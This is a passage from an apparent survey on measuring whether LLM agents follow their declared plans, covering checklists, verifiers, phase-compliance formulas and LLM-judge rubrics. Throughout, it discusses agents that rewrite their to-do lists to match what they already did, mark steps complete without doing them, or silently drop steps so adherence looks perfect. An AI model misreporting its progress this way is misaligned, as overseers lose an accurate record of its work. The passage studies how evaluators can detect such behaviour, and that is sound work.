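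This combines an end-to-end plan with a running checklist. The subgoals are set before the run, so the actor can't reword one to fit what it did. The actor also can't tick off subgoals. But the separation is only partial, because the same language model both acts and checks. If it misunderstands the request when doing the work, it may misunderstand it again when checking the work.

A subgoal can also be too loose to catch the most common errors. Across nine models, Xi and colleagues found that planning was strong and that agents failed mainly by breaking the user's constraints, more than by misusing tools. Suppose a user wants a hotel under a certain price, with the price confirmed on two sites. A planner that writes the subgoal "find a hotel" may mark it complete after the actor has checked only one site. C-World can also change a constraint mid-run, for example by moving a deadline, and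 the original graph will not include the new constraint.

Xi and colleagues score a run partly by comparing the times of its tool calls with the order the task requires, so the score does not depend entirely on a model's judgement. An evaluator could do the same with any checklist whose items leave a recognisable trace in the log.

In *StructAgent*, progress does not count until a separate verifier accepts evidence of it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, designed the system for work in desktop applications and on the web. It keeps a list of requirements for the current subgoal, useful values such as file paths, and the evidence collected so far. Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated. The planner picks a subgoal, the actor attempts it, and the verifier then inspects the environment and reaches a decision, $d_t$. The status $\sigma_i$ of requirement $r_i$ changes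 by a single rule:

$$\sigma_{i,t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{verified} & \text{if } d_t \text{ verifies } r_i,\\ \text{invalidated} & \text{if } d_t \text{ invalidates } r_i,\\ \sigma_{i,t} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent must put a column's total in cell B12 of a spreadsheet. The actor types a formula and reports that it has finished. The requirement stays pending until the verifier examines the cell. If the actor later pastes something over B12, the verifier can change the status to invalidated. Most to-do lists have no such status. The three statuses in Fan and colleagues' tool, for instance, do not distinguish an item the agent never started from one it finished and then broke.

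On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, StructAgent raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 27.0% to 46.9% and of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%. A stronger model, MiniMax-M3, improved from 75.2% to 78.9%. These results don't isolate the effect of the verifier. Another framework, Agent S3, reached 60.2% with the same 27B model, so most of that model's gain may come from features the two frameworks share.

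The results by task type show more clearly where evidence helps. With the 9B model, StructAgent solved 51.2% of the office tasks, compared with 33.0% for the best competing framework. Wu and colleagues point out that work on documents and spreadsheets leaves lasting results that a verifier can inspect. On Mind2Web's web tasks, StructAgent's overall advantage was about one percentage point or less, and it did worse than its competitors on shopping, where pages change and pop-ups interfere.

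A verifier has limits too, since it can misread the evidence and never checks a requirement that nobody listed. An evaluator should keep both the verifier's verdicts and the actor's ticks, because the verdicts measure how much of the task is done, while the ticks record what the actor believed it had done. A gap between the two is a sign of incoherence.

### What a checklist reveals and what overwriting hides

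Suppose an agent with Fan and colleagues' to-do tool is repairing the `kernS` bug and sends these versions of its list, among others:

| Item in the first list | First list | Third list | Last list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find `kernS` | in progress | completed | completed |
| Write a test that reproduces the crash | pending | in progress | – |
| Fix `kernS` | pending | pending | completed |
| Run the full test suite | pending | pending | completed, but now reads "Run the `kernS` tests" |

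After sending the third list, the agent immediately edits `kernS`, although the current item is to write a test. An evaluator can see this mismatch, but it doesn't yet prove a fault, because the agent may have been adding a temporary line to trace the crash. If the edit is the final fix and no test ever appears in the log, the agent has skipped an item.

An evaluator can often tell what an action was for. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label turns in software repairs as locating the code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix or something else. Its labels matched human annotators' labels at least 92.7% of the time. They did not compare the labels with the agents' lists, but an evaluator could. The comparison works only if the items are specific, because almost any action would serve an item such as "work on the bug".

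Item statuses can also reveal problems. An item that is still pending when the agent submits its patch is an obvious omission. An item that goes straight from pending to completed was never the current one, so the evaluator should check whether the agent did the work at all. If several items become completed in the same call, the agent has broken the rule against batching completions, although it may only have been late in updating the list.

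The last list shows none of this. All three of its items could be true, yet a user who saw only this list would think the agent had done everything it set out to do.

The earlier versions may still exist elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' harness discards the copies of the list that it shows to the model, but it adds the model's actions to the history, including the calls that contain each full list. In a long run, the harness may replace the oldest part of the history with a summary, written under instructions to keep what is still true and drop what is out of date. This could easily remove an abandoned item. An evaluator should therefore extract the lists, with their positions in the run, from the complete log of tool calls and not rely on the final list or what remains in the model's context.

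Even a complete set of versions may not explain why the list changed, because the to-do tool has no field for reasons, unlike an ExecPlan, which has a decision log. The order of events can still show whether the agent revised its plan before departing from it. If the agent had removed the test from its list before editing `kernS`, the change would have been a revision, though an unexplained one. In this run, it edited the function while the test was still the current item and updated the list afterwards to match.

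## Ways to measure whether actions match a plan

The agent that repaired `kernS` skipped one item on its first list, the test to reproduce the crash, and changed another, running only the `kernS` tests. A single score for plan-following would combine these two faults, so a developer reading it could not tell whether the agent had skipped a step or done it differently.

Evaluators have two main ways to get more detail. They can label each action with the kind of work it does and apply formulas to the labels, or they can give the trajectory to several LLM judges, each using different criteria. Either way, they first have to decide which faults to distinguish.

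### Six measures, and how each can fail alone

The plan for the Pittsburgh tour was to find the art museums on Wikipedia, work out a short route on the map, and write the route into the README file. An evaluator could ask six questions about a run that starts from this plan. A run can fail any one of them and pass the other five.

| Measure | Question | A run that fails only here |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the agent carry out every planned step? | It works out the route but never writes it into the README. |
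| Order | Did it take the steps in the planned order? | It writes a guessed route into the README, then opens the map, which happens to confirm the guess. |
| Extra work | Did it do anything outside the plan? | It writes the route into the README, then reorganises the repository. |
| Adherence | Did it do each step as the plan describes? | It locates every museum on the map, then puts the stops in a random order. |
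| Plan quality | Would the plan achieve the goal if the agent followed it? | The plan says to list the museums alphabetically, and the agent does exactly that. |
| Logical consistency | Do its statements and actions fit what it has already read and said? | The map shows a walk of seven kilometres, and the agent writes "three kilometres" next to the route. |

Coverage here means the share of planned steps that the agent carried out. Raghavendra and colleagues' coverage score instead compares the plan with the user's requirements, so it measures plan quality.

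Adherence is the broadest of the measures that compare actions with the plan, since missing, misplaced and extra steps all count against it. In the table's example, the agent avoids all three errors but still doesn't carry out a step as written. A program that only checked whether the agent had opened Wikipedia, the map and the README in that order would miss the problem with the random route. To catch it, someone has to read the step and compare it with what the agent did.

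In the alphabetical tour, the agent followed a bad plan perfectly. The user asked for an efficient route, but the plan didn't include finding one, so following it was bound to fail. If the agent had noticed the problem halfway through and worked out an efficient route without updating the plan, it would have scored lower on adherence but given the user what they wanted. A high adherence score is therefore a good sign only if the plan was also good.

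All these measures also depend on which version of the plan the evaluator uses, as the rewritten `kernS` list showed.

### Counting phases with formulas

Liu and colleagues give formulas for coverage, order and extra work. Their method suits an instructed plan with the same few phases in every task, such as the SWE-agent plan to navigate (N), reproduce the bug (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch (V). A program labels each action in the trajectory with one of these letters, or with another label if it fits none of the four phases. For example, writing a new test to reproduce the bug counts as R, but running the project's existing tests is outside the plan.

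Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ the number of phases, and $S$ the set of labels that appear at least once in the trajectory. The formulas are

$$\text{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{POC} = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}, \qquad \text{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|},$$

$$\text{PC} = (\text{PPC} \cdot \text{POC} \cdot \text{PPF})^{1/3}.$$

*Plan phase compliance* (PPC) is the fraction of planned phases that appear in the trajectory. *Plan phase fidelity* (PPF) falls below 1 when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't include. *Plan order compliance* (POC) uses $i_k$, the position in the trajectory of the first action that belongs to the plan's $k$-th phase. LIS (longest increasing subsequence) is the largest number of these positions that are in increasing order after the others are removed. Overall *plan compliance* (PC) is the geometric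 mean of the three, which Liu and colleagues chose so that a high score on one component can't fully make up for a low score on another.

They illustrate the formulas with three runs. The first is the nine-step repair of `nanops.py`, whose labels are N R R P V V V P V. The four phases first appear at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, which is the planned order, and there are no other labels, so every score is 1. The agent returned to patching at step 8, but this doesn't lower the order score because the formula ignores later visits to a phase. This suits software repair, where programmers often return to the code after a failed test.

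In the second run, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 trying to reproduce the bug and only then looked through the code, in steps 5 to 7. Listed in the order of the plan, the first occurrences are [5, 1, 8, 10]. Crossing out the 5 leaves 1, 8 and 10, which rise, so the longest increasing subsequence has length 3 and the order score is 3/4. All four phases appear. If nothing else does, the overall score is

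$$\text{PC} = (1 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91.$$

The patch did not fix the bug. The score of 0.91 may seem high for such a run because the cube root reduces the effect of any fault limited to one component.

The third run is the one that went straight from navigation to patching. It skipped two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Its order score is less clear. Liu and colleagues define $i_k$ only for phases that are present, and don't say whether absent phases still count in the denominator. Navigation came before patching, so the longest increasing subsequence has length 2. If $m$ is always the number of phases in the plan, then

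$$\text{POC} = \tfrac{2}{4}, \qquad \text{PC} = (0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63.$$

If $m$ is the number of phases that actually occurred, then

$$\text{POC} = \tfrac{2}{2}, \qquad \text{PC} = (0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.79.$$

The score is more likely 0.63, which mostly fits the published averages, though checking the code would settle the question. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, which lowers its coverage. If missing phases didn't count, its order score could still be close to 1. But its average order score is the same as its average coverage, at 0.72 on the issues it resolved and 0.76 on those it didn't. We would expect this if it took the remaining phases in order and the missing ones counted against it. One pair of averages doesn't fit: when the instructed plan had no validation phase, DeepSeek-V3's resolved runs averaged 0.72 for coverage and 0.77 for order,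 and order can't exceed coverage if missing phases always count. This could be an error in the table.

On that reading, the order score also depends on coverage. The third run took its two phases in the right order, but skipping the other phases halved its order score as well as its coverage score. To measure order alone, an evaluator should divide by the number of phases present and report coverage next to it.

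### What the phase scores leave out

Scores for some simple runs show how the formulas weight different faults. In the table, missing phases lower the order score, as they do in the calculation that gives 0.63.

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N R P V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N R P V P (edits the code again after the last test) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N R P V, then the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
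| R N P V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| N P V | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| N P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent tests its patch, changes the code again and submits the new version untested. This defeats the purpose of the plan, which was to validate the submitted patch, but the agent still gets a perfect score because it first validated after it first patched. Once the agent has visited all four phases, nothing it does afterwards can change its order score. The same rule can also be too harsh. If an agent runs a quick script at step 1 to see the crash and then follows the plan exactly, the script counts as the first occurrence of reproduction, and the agent loses a quarter of its order score.

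Fidelity also depends only on whether a kind of work appears, so running the existing tests once lowers the score as much as running them fifty times. It also doesn't distinguish useful extra work from a distraction. Devstral-small averaged about 0.80 for fidelity, the score for a run with the four planned phases and exactly one unplanned kind of work (4/5). Liu and colleagues observed that this model frequently ran the existing tests. They regard this as good practice that the plan should have included, so the low fidelity score in this case reveals a weakness in the plan.

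The labels record what kind of action the agent took, not whether it worked. In the second of Liu and colleagues' runs, the first action labelled as patching is the edit at step 8, even though that edit failed. A test that checks the wrong function would likewise count as reproduction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by phase may omit finer details.

The formulas take little effort to apply and always give the same score for the same labels, so Liu and colleagues could use them on many thousands of trajectories and eight versions of the plan. The scores also add information, because an evaluator can't estimate plan compliance from how long or complicated a run looks. Compliance correlated only very weakly (at most 0.2) with the number of distinct actions in a trajectory, the number of transitions between them or the number of loops.

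Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal for monitoring and training agents rather than maximising it, because an agent can have good reasons to adapt its instructions. They also suggest applying the formulas in other fields. For a science agent, the phases might be observation, research, hypothesis, experiment and analysis. Either fixed rules or a language model could assign the labels.

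Declared plans are harder to fit into this scheme because the agent writes different steps for each task. No ready-made label exists for "work out a short route", and under a label such as "used the map", the random route would count as matching the plan. LLM judges have an advantage here because they can read each step as the agent wrote it.

### Separate judges for goal, plan and action

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, divide the work among several LLM judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Each judge reads the trajectory with its own instructions and gives a score from 0 to 3, with reasons:

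- **Plan quality:** whether the plan suits the goal and makes good use of the available tools.
- **Plan adherence:** whether the agent's actions carry out its plan.
- **Logical consistency:** whether each step has a basis in what came before, and whether the agent obeys its standing instructions.
- **Execution efficiency:** whether the agent wastes or repeats work, whatever its plan was.
- **Tool selection:** whether it chooses the right tool for each subtask.
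- **Tool calling:** whether it gives the tool valid inputs and reads the output correctly.
- **Goal fulfilment:** whether the final result satisfies the user.

When the plan quality judge assesses the first plan, its instructions allow it to consider only the request, the tools and the information that the agent had at that moment. If the judge mentions anything that happened later, it has failed its task. For example, searching for libraries at Carnegie Mellon was a reasonable first plan even though the search returned nothing, but a judge that knew the result might mark the plan down.

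The plan adherence judge works in several steps:

1. It looks for sections of the trajectory labelled as a plan.
2. If there are none, it infers the plan from the agent's written thinking or from a to-do checklist.
3. If that also fails, it reports that it can't find a plan. It must not use the agent's actions to fill the gap.
4. It compares the actions with the plan and lists each departure, citing the place in the log. If the agent writes a new plan, the judge compares the later actions with that one.
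5. It gives a score according to this rubric:

| Score | Criteria, in brief |
|---|---|
| 3 | The agent completed every step correctly. It explained any departure, and the cause was an unforeseen external event. |
| 1–2 | The agent carried out most steps. Its minor departures have a plausible explanation, or one that is easy to infer from the context. |
| 0 | The agent skipped several steps, took them out of order or replaced them, and made no real attempt to explain why. |

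The rubric scores announced changes differently from silent ones, which is much the same as the distinction between a revision and a deviation. An agent that drops Pittsburgh's two closed museums can still get a 3, but only if it says so before dropping them.

In other respects, the judge has little discretion. If a plan calls for a particular tool and the agent doesn't use it, the judge must count this as a failure even if the final answer is just as good. In one example from the judge's instructions, the agent planned to locate an 85-page climate report with its search agent, but then tried to open a file called `2023_IPCC_report_85.pdf`, a name that no search had returned. In another, the agent planned to search every page of a list of paper submissions for an author called Yuri and the word "certain", but gave its final answer before finishing the search.

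A score of 1 from this judge could mean a missing step, a wrong order or unplanned work, and only the written reasons show which. DeepEval's *Plan Adherence*, the documentation for a metric in a public evaluation library, describes a mode that splits the judgement into three questions for a model called Jev. The questions are whether the agent took every planned step in order (weight 2), whether it took any major action outside the plan (weight 1) and how strictly it followed the plan overall (weight 1). The score is the weighted mean of the answers. This separates extra work from the rest, though coverage and order still share a question. If a clear "yes" to the first question counts as 1, an agent that takes every planned step in order scores at least 2/4, which meets the default pass mark of 0.5, even if it also reorganises the user's repository. A developer who cares about extra work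 should read the separate answers as well as the score.

Jia and colleagues' logical consistency judge covers more than logical consistency. In one of its examples, the agent remembered a statistic about women in computer science falling from 37% to 24% over three decades, and answered "30 years" without checking it. The agent had planned to verify the figure with its search tool, so it also failed to adhere to its plan. Another example is a plan that lacks the closing tag required by the instructions, a formatting mistake that has little to do with whether the run is coherent. The judge also looks for unfinished items on the agent's to-do list. A low score could therefore mean invented facts, an abandoned checklist or a missing tag.

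However, the plan quality and plan adherence judges rarely flagged the same cases. Jia and colleagues found that both judges flagged only about 9% of the cases that at least one of them flagged. Errors by the judges could also cause disagreement, but this low overlap is roughly what one would expect if writing a bad plan and failing to follow a plan are different faults.

### How well the judges find known errors

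Jia and colleagues tested the judges on TRAIL, a public dataset of 148 trajectories that Deshpande and colleagues published in 2025. Experts had marked the errors in each trajectory and rated their impact as low, medium or high. The dataset has 117 runs on GAIA, with 570 errors, and 31 on SWE-bench, with 239.

The GAIA runs are useful for evaluating plans because they all come from Hugging Face's Open Deep-Research, a harness that makes its agents write plans. A manager agent surveys what it knows, writes a high-level plan and gives subtasks to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan, makes up to four tool calls, and then updates its facts and plan before continuing.

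Jia and colleagues used 58 of these trajectories to develop the judges' instructions and the other 59, which contained 281 errors, to test them. Two people assigned each error to one or more judges, and a third checked the assignments. Every judge used Claude Sonnet 4. Three people then decided whether the judges had identified each error and cited the right place in the log. For comparison, Jia and colleagues also ran the single judge that comes with TRAIL, with and without an added description of how the agent works.

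| Judges | Errors found | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judges, combined | 267 of 281 (95%) | 241 of 281 (86%) |
| Single judge with a description of the agent | 154 of 281 (55%) | 138 of 281 (49%) |
| Single judge without the description | 151 of 281 (54%) | 87 of 281 (31%) |

Location matters because a developer who learns only that a long run contains an error still has to search for it. The description of the agent helped the single judge a lot with locating errors but hardly at all with detecting them. Knowing how the agent works therefore probably doesn't explain why the separate judges detected 113 more errors than the better single judge. Low-impact errors were the hardest for both kinds of judge to detect. The separate judges detected 46 of the 57, compared with all 129 high-impact errors, while the single judge detected only 13 with the description and 17 without it.

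This does not show that dividing the criteria caused the difference. The separate judges had several attempts at each trajectory, and their instructions included examples of errors by the same agent. A fairer comparison would run the single judge as many times, with the same examples, and combine its findings. The figure of 267 also counts only the known errors that the judges caught between them, so a judge that flagged every step would score well.

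### The plan judges on their own

The combined result is weak evidence about plans, because most of the errors were unrelated to them. Annotators assigned 140 of the 281 errors to the logical consistency judge, 128 to tool calling, 65 to plan adherence and 14 to plan quality. They could assign an error to more than one judge. Of the 65 plan adherence errors, 52 were rated as high impact.

| Result on the test set | Plan adherence | Plan quality |
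|---|---|---|
| Labelled errors | 65 | 14 |
| Found (recall) | 89.2% | 71.4% |
| Located | 86.2% | 57.1% |
| Precision of findings | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between repeated runs ($\alpha$) | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The adherence judge did better than the plan quality judge on every row. This makes sense because the log shows whether a planned search was run, while people can disagree about whether a plan is efficient or detailed enough. The plan quality results are also very uncertain. That judge found 10 of only 14 errors, so finding one more or one fewer would have changed its recall by seven percentage points.

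The plan quality judge had an accuracy of 92.5% and a precision of 37%, where precision is the share of its findings that were counted as correct. These and the other published figures fit a count of exactly 281 cases: 10 plan quality errors found, 4 missed, 17 other errors wrongly flagged, and 250 correctly left alone. All of these cases are errors that TRAIL's annotators had already marked. If this reconstruction is right, the 17 "false" findings were real errors that another judge was meant to catch, such as a poor choice of tool, rather than false alarms.

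Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to their judges finding real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed, which were counted as false findings. These findings could not have affected precision if the count included only the errors the annotators had marked. Either way, the precision figures don't show how often a judge complains about a correct step, which is what a developer reading the complaints most needs to know.

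To measure repeatability, Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same trajectories. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 when all the scores match and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Liu and colleagues object that scores from LLM judges are expensive and may be unstable. The adherence judge's $\alpha$ of 0.83 suggests that instability is a modest problem for that measure, at least with a fixed model and fixed instructions. The plan-quality judge was the least stable of the six tested. Its $\alpha$ rose from 0.63 to 0.81 after Jia and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite its instructions with a more detailed rubric. A more repeatable judge isn't necessarily more accurate, since it may repeat the same mistake.

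The wording of the instructions also affects how many errors a judge finds. In a separate test, the plan quality judge found 33.3% of the labelled errors with general instructions, 52.4% with handwritten additions for this agent, and up to 76.2% after automatic optimisation. These percentages aren't comparable with the 71.4% in the table, because another language model decided which errors counted as found and was stricter than the human checkers. Two teams that both report "plan quality" may be measuring different things if their instructions differ.

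Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a data company that develops TruLens, the open-source library the judges run in. Their other test used Snowflake's own data agent and covered only logical consistency and execution efficiency. Across 17 trajectories, the judges' scores matched human scores 82% of the time on a three-point scale. Snowflake has an interest in the judges doing well, and people had to decide case by case whether a judge's comments amounted to finding an error. A replication by another group would therefore be useful, preferably one in which the people checking the reports don't know which judge wrote them.

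### When there is no plan to compare

In the revised version of their study, Jia and colleagues also include TRAIL's 31 SWE-bench trajectories. They ran the judges for logical consistency, execution efficiency and tool calling, but not the two plan judges, because the agents in those runs had stated no plan.

Leaving the plan judges out was the right decision because the agents had not written plans. An adherence score of 0 would mean that they had ignored their plans, and a 3 would mean that they had followed them. An agent can fix a bug in an orderly way without writing down a plan, and the other judges can still assess whether its steps make sense. If the harness supplied a plan, the evaluator could still use Liu and colleagues' formulas to measure compliance with it.

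Some tools treat a missing plan differently and give it the highest score. According to DeepEval's *Plan Quality* documentation, the metric extracts the task and the plan from the trajectory and uses a language model to score how well they fit. If nothing in the trajectory states or implies a plan, the metric passes by default with a score of 1. The library's plan adherence metric has the same default. When Jev is the judge, each question has an option for "the agent states no plan", and an agent with no plan still scores 1.

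This can badly distort an average. Suppose a developer tests an agent 100 times. It writes a plan in 40 runs, with an average adherence of 0.6, and writes nothing in the other 60. The reported average would be

$$\frac{40 \times 0.6 + 60 \times 1}{100} = 0.84.$$

If the developer then stopped the agent from planning, the average would rise to a perfect 1. The documentation warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the trajectory doesn't include the agent's reasoning, but someone who looks only at a dashboard of averages could easily miss this. It would be more informative to leave runs without a plan unscored and report that the agent stated a plan in 40 of 100 runs and averaged 0.6 in those.

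The share of runs without a plan is worth investigating separately, because a plan can be missing for several reasons. The agent may not have written one, the log may omit it (as can happen with OpenDev's subagents), or the judge may have overlooked an unlabelled plan. Only the first reason reflects the agent's behaviour, and an evaluator can often identify the other two by reading a few of the raw logs.

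Both sets of judges look for a plan in the agent's thinking, which reduces the number of runs counted as having no plan. DeepEval accepts any statement that implies how the agent will approach the task. This helps when an agent plans carefully without using the word "plan", but it can also mean that a whole run is judged against a passing remark. If the only statement of intent in a shopping task is "I'll look at the order history", the agent can adhere to it perfectly with one click, however badly it handles the rest of the task. A plan quality judge would have to detect that the "plan" covered almost none of the task.

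## Which plan to judge by when the plan changes

Each of these measures compares the agent's actions with a plan. An agent may have written a dozen versions of its plan by the end of a long run, and the choice of version can determine the score.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add an export feature to a reporting tool so that people can save any report as a spreadsheet. The agent writes steps A to E before it starts, copies them into a running checklist and updates the list as it works. It stops when every item on the list is done.

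| Initial plan | Final checklist |
|---|---|
| A. Read the code that builds reports | A. Done |
| B. Write the export function | B. Done |
| C. Add an "Export" button | C. Done |
| D. Test the export on the largest report | F. Tidy the formatting of the code: done |
| E. Describe the export in the user guide | G. Write a summary of the change: done |

Let $P_0$ be the steps in the initial plan, $P_n$ the steps in the final checklist, and $X$ the steps that the agent carried out (A, B, C, F and G). Coverage is then

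$$\frac{|P_0 \cap X|}{|P_0|} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{|P_n \cap X|}{|P_n|} = \frac{5}{5} = 100\%.$$

Both figures are correct. Someone who sees only the final list can't tell that the agent ever meant to test the export. The saved versions show that it dropped D and E, and when, but not whether dropping them was a mistake. For example, the tool might generate its user guide from the code, which would make E unnecessary. An evaluator can use the 60% figure as a reason to look into the two dropped steps.

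### The case for the initial plan

The argument for judging by the initial plan goes like this:

1. An evaluator should have a fixed standard before the behaviour begins.
2. An agent can rewrite a checklist to fit what it has already done.
3. Agreement between the actions and the checklist may therefore be empty.

Liu and colleagues follow the rule about fixing the standard in advance by specifying which sequence of phases counts as compliance for each of their eight versions of the instructed plan. For example, running the project's existing tests is extra work under the default plan, but another version requires it before navigation and again after validation. Fixing the standard in advance stops the agent from influencing it, but the standard can still be a poor one.

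The rule also doesn't fully support the argument. A step has to exist before the actions it covers, but not before the whole run. If the agent adds F to its list at action 60 and starts on it at action 61, the list saved at action 60 is a fixed standard for what follows. The rule excludes the *final* list as a standard for the whole run, but an evaluator can still use the series of lists if each action is compared with the version in force at the time.

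Whether an agent can rewrite its list depends on the harness. With Fan and colleagues' to-do tool, the agent can drop an item just by leaving it out of the next version. *MetaDecomp* (2026) describes a stricter design. A reviewer edits the list of steps during the run, and each edit must refer to an existing step, called an anchor. The edit can insert one step before or after the anchor, or replace the anchor with one other step. If the list has steps $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the new list is

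$$D^+ = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \left(\mathbf{u}_i \,\|\, [\tilde d_i] \,\|\, \mathbf{v}_i\right),$$

where $\|$ means joining lists end to end (and the product sign joins all the pieces in order), $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the steps inserted before and after step $i$, and $\tilde d_i$ is either the original step or its single replacement. Every old step leaves exactly one step in its place, so the list can grow but never shrink. Any step that the reviewer doesn't mention stays.

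These rules would still allow the final checklist in the example, because the reviewer could replace D with F and E with G. But the edits would record that tidying the formatting had replaced testing the export, which an evaluator would notice immediately. With a tool that replaces the whole list, the evaluator has to work out which old item, if any, each new one replaced.

Oota and colleagues provide the best evidence that agreement between an agent's plan and its actions can be uninformative. They ran two kinds of agent on the same 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. One wrote a complete plan and followed it without changes. The other carried out one step at a time and could rewrite the remaining steps after each result. They measured adherence as the share of its planned steps that an agent completed.

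| Model | Fixed plan: adherence | Fixed plan: tasks solved | Revisable plan: adherence | Revisable plan: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 87.1% | 55.6% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86.4% | 55.0% | 100% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 93.0% | 51.5% | 100% | 55.0% |

The agents with revisable plans completed every planned step in every run, yet failed 34% to 45% of the tasks, so adherence could not distinguish their successful runs from their failures. Rewriting probably explains part of the perfect score, because an agent can remove a step it cannot complete. The revisable plans were also shorter, with about four steps per task compared with about six, which made them easier to finish within the 24-action limit. Rewriting may account for some of the difference in length, or the planner may have written shorter plans from the start.

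The same results also count against simply preferring fixed plans, since the agents that could revise solved more tasks with all three models. Even when they could revise their plans, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B completed only about 80% of the steps in them on Mind2Web's web tasks.

A direct test would score the runs with revisable plans a second time, against the first plan each agent wrote. If adherence fell from 100% to 70%, for example, 30 points of the original score would have depended on rewriting the plan. No published study appears to have scored the same runs against both the first plan and the revised one. Anyone who has kept the logs could do so with little extra work.

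### The case for the running checklist

The opposing argument has three premises: the agent writes its first plan before it has seen most of the evidence, a sensible agent changes its plan when the evidence calls for it, and a coarse plan fits too many different runs. If all three are true, the checklist is the better standard because it is more current and more specific.

Early plans go out of date at very different rates. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) calls this loss of relevance *plan drift*. A general plan in chess, such as controlling the centre, stays useful for many moves but gives little guidance on the next one. A specific sequence of moves gives clear guidance, but one unexpected reply can make it worthless. Plans also last longer when the planner is accurate and the environment is stable.

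This puts two of the premises in tension, because making a plan coarser weakens the objection that it is out of date but strengthens the objection that it is too vague. "Add an export feature" would still hold after almost anything the agent might discover in the code, but nearly any run would fit it. A plan that named the function to edit and the arguments to pass would rule out most runs, but one surprise in the first file could make it obsolete. Step D is less open to both objections because it names a result that an evaluator can look for and doesn't depend on how the agent writes the export function.

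Even when a plan is specific, people can disagree about whether a run fits it. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge whether the agent had followed the structure of its declared plan in each of 100 ALFWorld runs. The two agreed on 71 runs, compared with about 55 expected by chance ($\kappa = 0.35$). In one run, the plan was to find a pillow, take it, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. The agent took the first pillow from an armchair and immediately issued a command to take the second. It then carried the first to the sofa, returned to the armchair and repeated the command to take the second. A reader who allows extra actions between planned steps could match this run to the plan in order, but a stricter reader could object that the agent tried to take the second pillow too early.

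The initial plan is clearly the wrong standard if the user changes the task. *DynaRev* (2026) is a benchmark that builds such changes into web tasks. It divides each task into small constraints that an evaluator can check separately, leaves some out of the agent's opening instruction, and introduces the rest during the run. Some later messages replace or relax an existing constraint. Others do so only if a condition is met, which the agent has to check on the website. The benchmark links each constraint to the message that introduced or changed it.

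An evaluator could label the steps of a plan in the same way. If the user says halfway through that someone else will write the user guide, that message is the reason for dropping step E, and the agent doesn't need to explain the change. Step D is still based on the original request.

Sensible agents revise their plans, as the gains from replanning in Erdogan and colleagues' web agent suggest. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns that an agent instructed to follow an incorrect plan may not be able to recover. An evaluator who rewarded adherence to the first plan would add to the pressure to follow it even when it is wrong.

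But some revisions make a plan worse, so an evaluator can't assume that the latest version is the best. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares agents' revised plans with plans written by people, and separately tests whether replanning leads to more completed tasks. A human plan doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote, so it can show that a revision improved the plan, which neither the agent's first plan nor its last can do. However, someone has to write one for every task, and a good revision might take an approach that the human planner didn't think of.

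### How judges treat a change of plan

The final checklist in the export example could come from very different runs. Here are three ways in which E might have disappeared:

| What the log shows | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agent finds that the tool generates the user guide from the code. It says so, removes E and starts F. | A revision, with a reason that an evaluator can check |
| The agent removes E without comment, then starts F. | A revision without a reason |
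| The agent starts F while E is the current item, and removes E afterwards. | A deviation, followed by an update to match |

All three runs would score 60% against the initial plan and 100% against the final list. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know whether the change came before the action and why the agent made it.

Jia and colleagues' instructions to their plan adherence judge cover both points. The judge switches to a new plan only once the agent has written it, so F would count as a departure in the third run above, where E was still in force. For full marks, the agent must also explain any departure and have an external cause for it.

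The rubric is more lenient about replacing a plan than departing from it. An agent that realises its own plan was badly designed and does something better can get full marks only if it writes a new plan first, because the cause of the change isn't external. This is a sensible incentive, since a new plan tells the evaluator what to expect. But it also lets an agent avoid the stricter test by calling any departure a new plan.

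Jia and colleagues use a different judge, the one for plan quality, to decide whether a new plan was justified. That judge reads the results and errors just before the change, identifies what triggered it, and decides whether the new plan deals with the problem. An arbitrary or unexplained change counts against the agent, as does a failure to change the plan. In one example, an agent failed at the first two steps of its plan and then produced an "updated" plan identical to the original. Even if its actions matched that plan perfectly, repeating the plan made no sense after the failures.

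Dividing the work between two judges is reasonable, but the less reliable judge gets the hardest question. The search agent in their test complicates that question because it replans every few tool calls, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a new plan may have no trigger to identify. An evaluator who looks only at the adherence scores could also miss a gradual change, because the agent could follow each short-lived plan closely while the plans moved away from the original.

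Oota and colleagues give their adherence judge a more lenient instruction. If an agent explicitly revises the rest of its plan, the judge must use the new version and must not penalise a "valid revision" for differing from the old plan. The instruction doesn't define a valid revision or require the agent to give a reason. Their plan quality judge may consider only the goal, the tools and the initial plan.

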